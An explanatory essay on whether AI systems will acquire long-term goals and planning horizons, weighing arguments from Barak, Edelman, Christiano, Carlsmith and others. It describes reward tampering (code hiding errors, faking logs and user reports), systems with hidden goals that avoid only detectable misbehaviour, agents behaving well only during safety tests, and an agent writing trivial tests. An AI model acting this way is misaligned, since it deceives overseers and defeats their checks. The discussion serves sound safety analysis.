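Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that selecting for other qualities lowers the average intelligence score of those selected, even if intelligence helps at every level. Suppose companies add up 16 unrelated, equally important traits, including intelligence, and hire people from the top 0.1% on the total. Those people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.37/√16 = 0.84 on each trait. That is almost exactly the score of large-company chief executives, even though every extra point of intelligence in this example improves performance by the same amount. The number 16 is arbitrary and real traits overlap,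 but modest average scores are still compatible with large returns to intelligence, including for a system that scores far above any person.

### Does planning keep paying?

In a reply to Barak and Edelman, the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with chaotic systems. In a chaotic system that stays within a fixed range, small measurement errors grow until information about the starting point is useless. But resources and technology don't stay within a fixed range on the timescales that matter. Economies have grown for a long time without levelling off, and a planner can add to that growth without predicting its details.

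The benefit of better planning can be hard to see in a single year but becomes clearer over time. Suppose one company plans better than its rival and therefore grows by an average of two percentage points more each year, while luck typically moves the gap between them by ten points a year in either direction. Ignoring compounding, the expected lead after $n$ years is $2n$ points, and the typical effect of luck is $10\sqrt{n}$ points. The better planner has a 58% chance of being ahead after one year and an 84% chance after 25 years, when the expected lead and the typical effect of luck are both 50 points.

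In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, Barak replied that the predictable part of the future usually follows a simple rule and the rest is noise. He argued that simple rules should do best in the long run because complicated ones are more sensitive to noise. If one company outgrows another because it reinvests more of its profit, for instance, people can follow that rule as well as any AI system can. Kosoy answered that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now. Neither measured how much of the advantage in long-term planning comes from rules simple enough for people to use. An experiment would have to give human managers the best simple rules before comparing their performance with an AI planner's.

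Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* makes an argument close to Barak's when it says that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly. It accepts that AI could still help to win them. That concession matters a lot for what companies will deploy, because a company only has to predict better than its rivals.

### Feedback that arrives after the task

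Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably do best on short, well-defined work, but he objected that developers may lengthen the training horizon even if nobody wants a long-term planner. In *Mechanism 1*, one of his replies to the essay, he describes how this could happen with a system that writes code.

Reviewers could read the code and the system's explanation of it, or the developer could run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Experience with human engineers suggests that running the code helps a great deal, especially when reviewers are less able to judge the engineer's decisions. But training on the first hour's results also rewards code that hides errors, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. The developer may discover some of this weeks later, after noticing that customers have stopped coming back, and may then be tempted to label those cases as failures and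 train on them.

The coding task still takes the same time, but its reward now depends on what happens weeks later. Training may teach the system not to tamper, or it may teach the system to avoid only the tampering that somebody would eventually discover. In the second case, the system has a reason to care about events long after the task ends, so a short task has produced a long goal horizon.

Christiano compares this to overfitting. Suppose 5% of the candidate systems behave well because they have long-term goals, while the other 95% tamper whenever they can. Removing the systems that misbehave leaves only the 5%. If instead another 5% are honest and only 90% tamper, removing the tamperers leaves equal numbers of honest systems and systems with hidden long-term goals, and further checks of the same kind can't separate them. The outcome depends on how common each kind was to begin with,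 which nobody knows.

Late feedback doesn't have to slow training down, because a developer can assign a provisional reward at once and correct it when better information arrives. Late feedback also teaches the system what works in the long run, so it would be attractive even without any tampering. Spotify similarly used listening over the following two months, although it put this information into a prediction instead of correcting past rewards.

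Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore a well-known danger. Some damage from tampering would be visible, and an untrustworthy system would hurt its owner much as a dishonest employee or careless accounting does. In *Mechanism 1*, Christiano answers that visible damage leads companies to retrain, because retraining can quickly remove any problem common enough to affect profits. A company that holds back may also lose business to one that doesn't. Another participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each user gets the benefit and society bears most of the risk.

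In 2022, Christiano "wildly" guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. David Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that one-step training with a judge's approval should prevent problems such as tampering with the reward signal. But this training also gives up the outcome feedback that Christiano expects to work better, so the choice depends partly on how much performance a company will sacrifice.

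### Services and agents

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued in 2019 that AI could develop as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Even AI research could work this way, with one service proposing designs and others testing them, so no single system would have to pursue a goal for years.

Barak described a similar arrangement in his exchange with Christiano. A company's leaders might aim for profits in ten years, but they would set concrete targets for their developers, such as a faster website or more users. Different AI systems would propose a feature, write it, test it and measure the result. Each would have a short-term objective, and the system proposing a feature would have to specify which measure the feature was supposed to improve.

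Christiano agreed that companies would probably divide work like this, but worried about what happens when the systems know much more than the people in charge. A testing system that gets credit for finding serious faults has a reason to exaggerate them, and a coding system has a reason to dismiss them. The managers would be like people who know nothing about software but have to settle arguments between senior engineers who care only about looking good today. People usually manage experts by building up trust over years, which is difficult with a system that optimises only for short-term results.

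The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools that only advise, because a system is slower when a person has to approve every step and learns more when it can choose its own experiments and data. Coding products have moved in this direction. Composer 2, for instance, doesn't hand each step back to a programmer. But it works on a bounded request, so its success supports Gwern's claim about agents without refuting Drexler's claim about bounded tasks. The services Drexler describes can be agents, and an agent can take 300 steps to fix a bug and then stop.

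### How long is a long task?

Some of the disagreement disappears if long tasks can be learned from short-term feedback. In the same discussion, Christiano summarised several views on this. A fairly common one is that training cost grows in proportion to the horizon, so AI systems will be relatively bad at long tasks. He listed three replies:

- Almost all long tasks offer plenty of feedback over short periods to anyone who knows what to look for.
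- People are also bad at long tasks, so AI systems may not be at a disadvantage compared with people.
- Most sophisticated planning consists of short mental steps, such as reasoning about a plan and revising it, applied to a question about the distant future.

The first reply fits software well, since a program either runs or fails within minutes. It fits less well where early signs can mislead. For example, showing more advertisements can raise clicks for a few weeks and then teach people to ignore them. The second reply is plausible for business strategy, because a chief executive may make only a few comparable major decisions in a career. People get too little feedback to become very good at these decisions, but an AI system would also have few real examples to learn from.

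Christiano leaned towards the third. Pre-training scores language models one token at a time, but it still gives them a good deal of information about how events unfold over months and years. They could apply this information to a long-term question in a few minutes of reasoning. He was less sure about forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, where the value of a mental step may become clear only much later. If those skills matter most, training on short tasks could leave a gap that better short-term reasoning doesn't close.

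Replying to a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, Barak put the question in economic terms. If the benefit of a longer horizon levels off while the cost of training rises quickly, the most profitable horizon could stay short for a long time. How it responds to cheaper training depends on the shape of the benefit. Suppose first that each doubling of the horizon $H$ adds the same value, so the total benefit is $a\ln H$, and that training costs $c$ per unit of horizon. The net benefit is highest where

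$$\frac{a}{H} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H^* = \frac{a}{c}.$$

If the cost falls to a tenth, the best horizon becomes ten times longer. Now suppose that chaos limits the benefit to $V(1-e^{-H/\tau})$, where $\tau$ is the time over which prediction loses most of its value. The best horizon is then

$$H^* = \tau\,\ln\frac{V}{c\,\tau},$$

as long as the cost is low enough for any horizon to pay. Cutting the cost to a tenth now adds only $2.3\tau$. With $\tau$ at ten days, that is 23 days, however long the horizon already was. Barak's sweet spot would hardly move in the second case, whereas in the first it would move outward with every fall in cost. Developers could learn which case is closer to the truth by measuring how much each doubling of the horizon improves results on a given kind of work.

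### Long-term plans from short-term systems

Carlsmith thinks that in many cases people don't need AI systems with long-term goals for the work that would make AI safer. Systems that work over short periods could write research papers under supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code and test security. People would still have to check the results, and they could think about long-term side effects themselves.

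Some tasks may be both long and too hard for people to do unaided. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes the next steps and updates them as circumstances change, but it optimises only for the reward it gets for each proposal. If the person can reliably recognise good next steps, the system earns the most reward by proposing steps that lead to the billion dollars, so the plan extends much further into the future than the system's own goal.

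This is the reasoning behind *MONA*, and it has the same weak point, because the person may not recognise good steps. Carlsmith notes that such a failure would produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for taking power. He lists other doubts. The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people to check. Developers may be unable to control whether a system's goals stay short-term, and somebody could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Training a long-term system directly may also work better.

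Carlsmith also sees strong commercial reasons to train for long-term goals, since a company cares about next year's profit and would like a system that works toward it. Safety training also encourages attention to the long term. A developer who teaches a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse whether the bomb would go off tomorrow or in ten years, although the training may cover only a single conversation. A system may therefore need to take distant harms into account without trying to bring about any particular distant result. Carlsmith expects people to train systems with long-term goals even where short-term ones would do.

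### Restricting long-term planning

If long-term planners are more dangerous and only slightly more useful, society might be better off avoiding them. Barak and Edelman favour more work on systems that are equally powerful but restricted to short horizons, which could also help people monitor other AI systems. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues went further, proposing that governments ban developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the agent was safe.

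Whether such restraint could last without a law depends on how large an advantage long-term systems offer. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that the advantage might only equal that of a 50% increase in computing power, and that almost everyone would still switch. Another reader thought trust could discourage the switch. If people with AI advisers are about as capable as an independent AI system, customers and partners may prefer to deal with the people.

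A legal limit would also have to specify which horizon it restricts. A limit on the training horizon is the easiest to write, because a regulator could inspect the length of training episodes and the delay before rewards. But it would restrict coding agents with long sessions, and it could miss a system that is rewarded at each step by a judge that favours long-term plans. A limit on the goal horizon would address the danger more directly, but nobody can yet measure a model's goals reliably. A limit on how long a system may run without human approval would be easier to enforce, though it wouldn't prevent a system from pursuing a long-term goal across several approved runs.

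### What has changed since 2022

Reinforcement learning now has more than the "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings that Barak and Edelman described. Developers of GLM-5 and Composer 2 use it for software work, and the bug-fixing agent in *MCP-Universe RL* improved greatly with it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel is sceptical of this approach, because a system that could learn on the job wouldn't need to practise each skill in advance. His post shows that laboratories are paying for the practice, but not how well it works.

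Coding resembles chess more closely than Barak and Edelman expected. They thought AlphaZero had an advantage that real-world systems would lack, because it could return to an earlier position and try another move. But a developer can often restore a copy of a software project and let an agent try again thousands of times. A company's managers can't rerun last year with a different strategy.

Other parts of the essay have held up better. The essay predicted that powerful systems would come from training on short-term objectives, and language models still learn most of what they know from next-token prediction. It also predicted that AI engineers would be more useful than AI chief executives. Agents have improved quickly on software tasks, with METR's time horizon reaching many hours, while the language model that ran Anthropic's shop lost money in the project's first phase. That comparison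 isn't quite fair, because laboratories have put far more effort into coding than into management. A proper test would give AI systems comparable training for management, then compare independent AI managers with people who have AI advisers.

The essay's claim that short-term systems "cannot by design" have long-term goals looks too strong, since Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce such goals. They think this is unlikely to happen consistently, and give the example of a system that writes both code and the tests for its future code. If training rewards each task separately, the system gains nothing by accepting a low score now for writing a faulty test that makes later tasks easier. But the example assumes that a test and the code it checks belong to separate tasks. In *MONA*'s programming experiment, both were part of the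 same episode, and ordinary training taught the agent to write trivial tests.

Companies now also train models specifically for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of one such model. The model could take on hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence also made unwanted actions more likely. OpenAI suspended access after staff found failures that the tests before deployment had missed. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

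This supports the claim that developers want systems for long tasks, and it shows that safety checks on short tasks can miss problems that appear only over long ones. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model can be too persistent in today's task without having any goals for next year. The remedy OpenAI describes partly resembles Christiano's scenario, because the company used failures it discovered in deployment to improve the model. OpenAI's summary doesn't include enough detail to tell whether this taught the model to behave well or to avoid detectable failures.

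Neither author appears to have revised the essay. They described it at the time as partly an adversarial collaboration and as closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as at Harvard. His posts from September 2025 to January 2026 cover subjects such as the economics of AI and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and none of their titles refers to the argument about horizons.

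### What deployed systems need and what they get

A task can be long because it has many routine steps, because the system has to wait, or because early decisions limit later ones. Only the last case requires foresight, so the growth in long tasks doesn't by itself show that most systems need long-horizon training.

| Use | What makes it long | What long-horizon training could add |
|---|---|---|
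| Answering a customer's question | Usually nothing | Little |
| Running a payroll | Many steps of a known procedure | Little, because reliability matters more |
| Watching a training run | Hours of waiting with few decisions | Little |
| Recommending a podcast | The effect appears over weeks | Some, but a proxy can often replace it |
| Fixing a difficult bug | Many decisions that depend on one another | Probably a lot, and automatic tests make it affordable |
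| Running a company | Years of decisions that depend on one another | Possibly a lot, but with few episodes to learn from |

The essay's argument remains strongest for the last row. If training took 10,000 episodes of ten years each, it would need 100,000 years of company history under the system's control. A developer would have to use a simulation instead, and the system would learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Short-term objectives and human judgement are likely to remain the practical choice there, even if a perfect long-term planner would do better.

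If one counts each use separately, most deployed systems probably fall into the upper rows and don't need long-horizon training of their own. But many of them may run on models that have had it, because companies usually build their products on a general model that someone else trained. Suppose long-horizon training adds $50 million to the cost of a model that customers use for ten billion tasks. If only one task in a hundred benefits, and each of those becomes worth a dollar more, the total benefit is $100 million. The developer then has good reason to pay for the training, and the other 99% of tasks run on the same model unless the developer also offers a cheaper one without it.

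A company that wants a simple customer-service assistant may therefore get a model that has learned to persist through obstacles for hours. Limiting the assistant to short conversations and a few tools removes most opportunities to use that habit but doesn't undo the training. The company should ask the developer what the model was trained on and test how it behaves when it can't complete a request.
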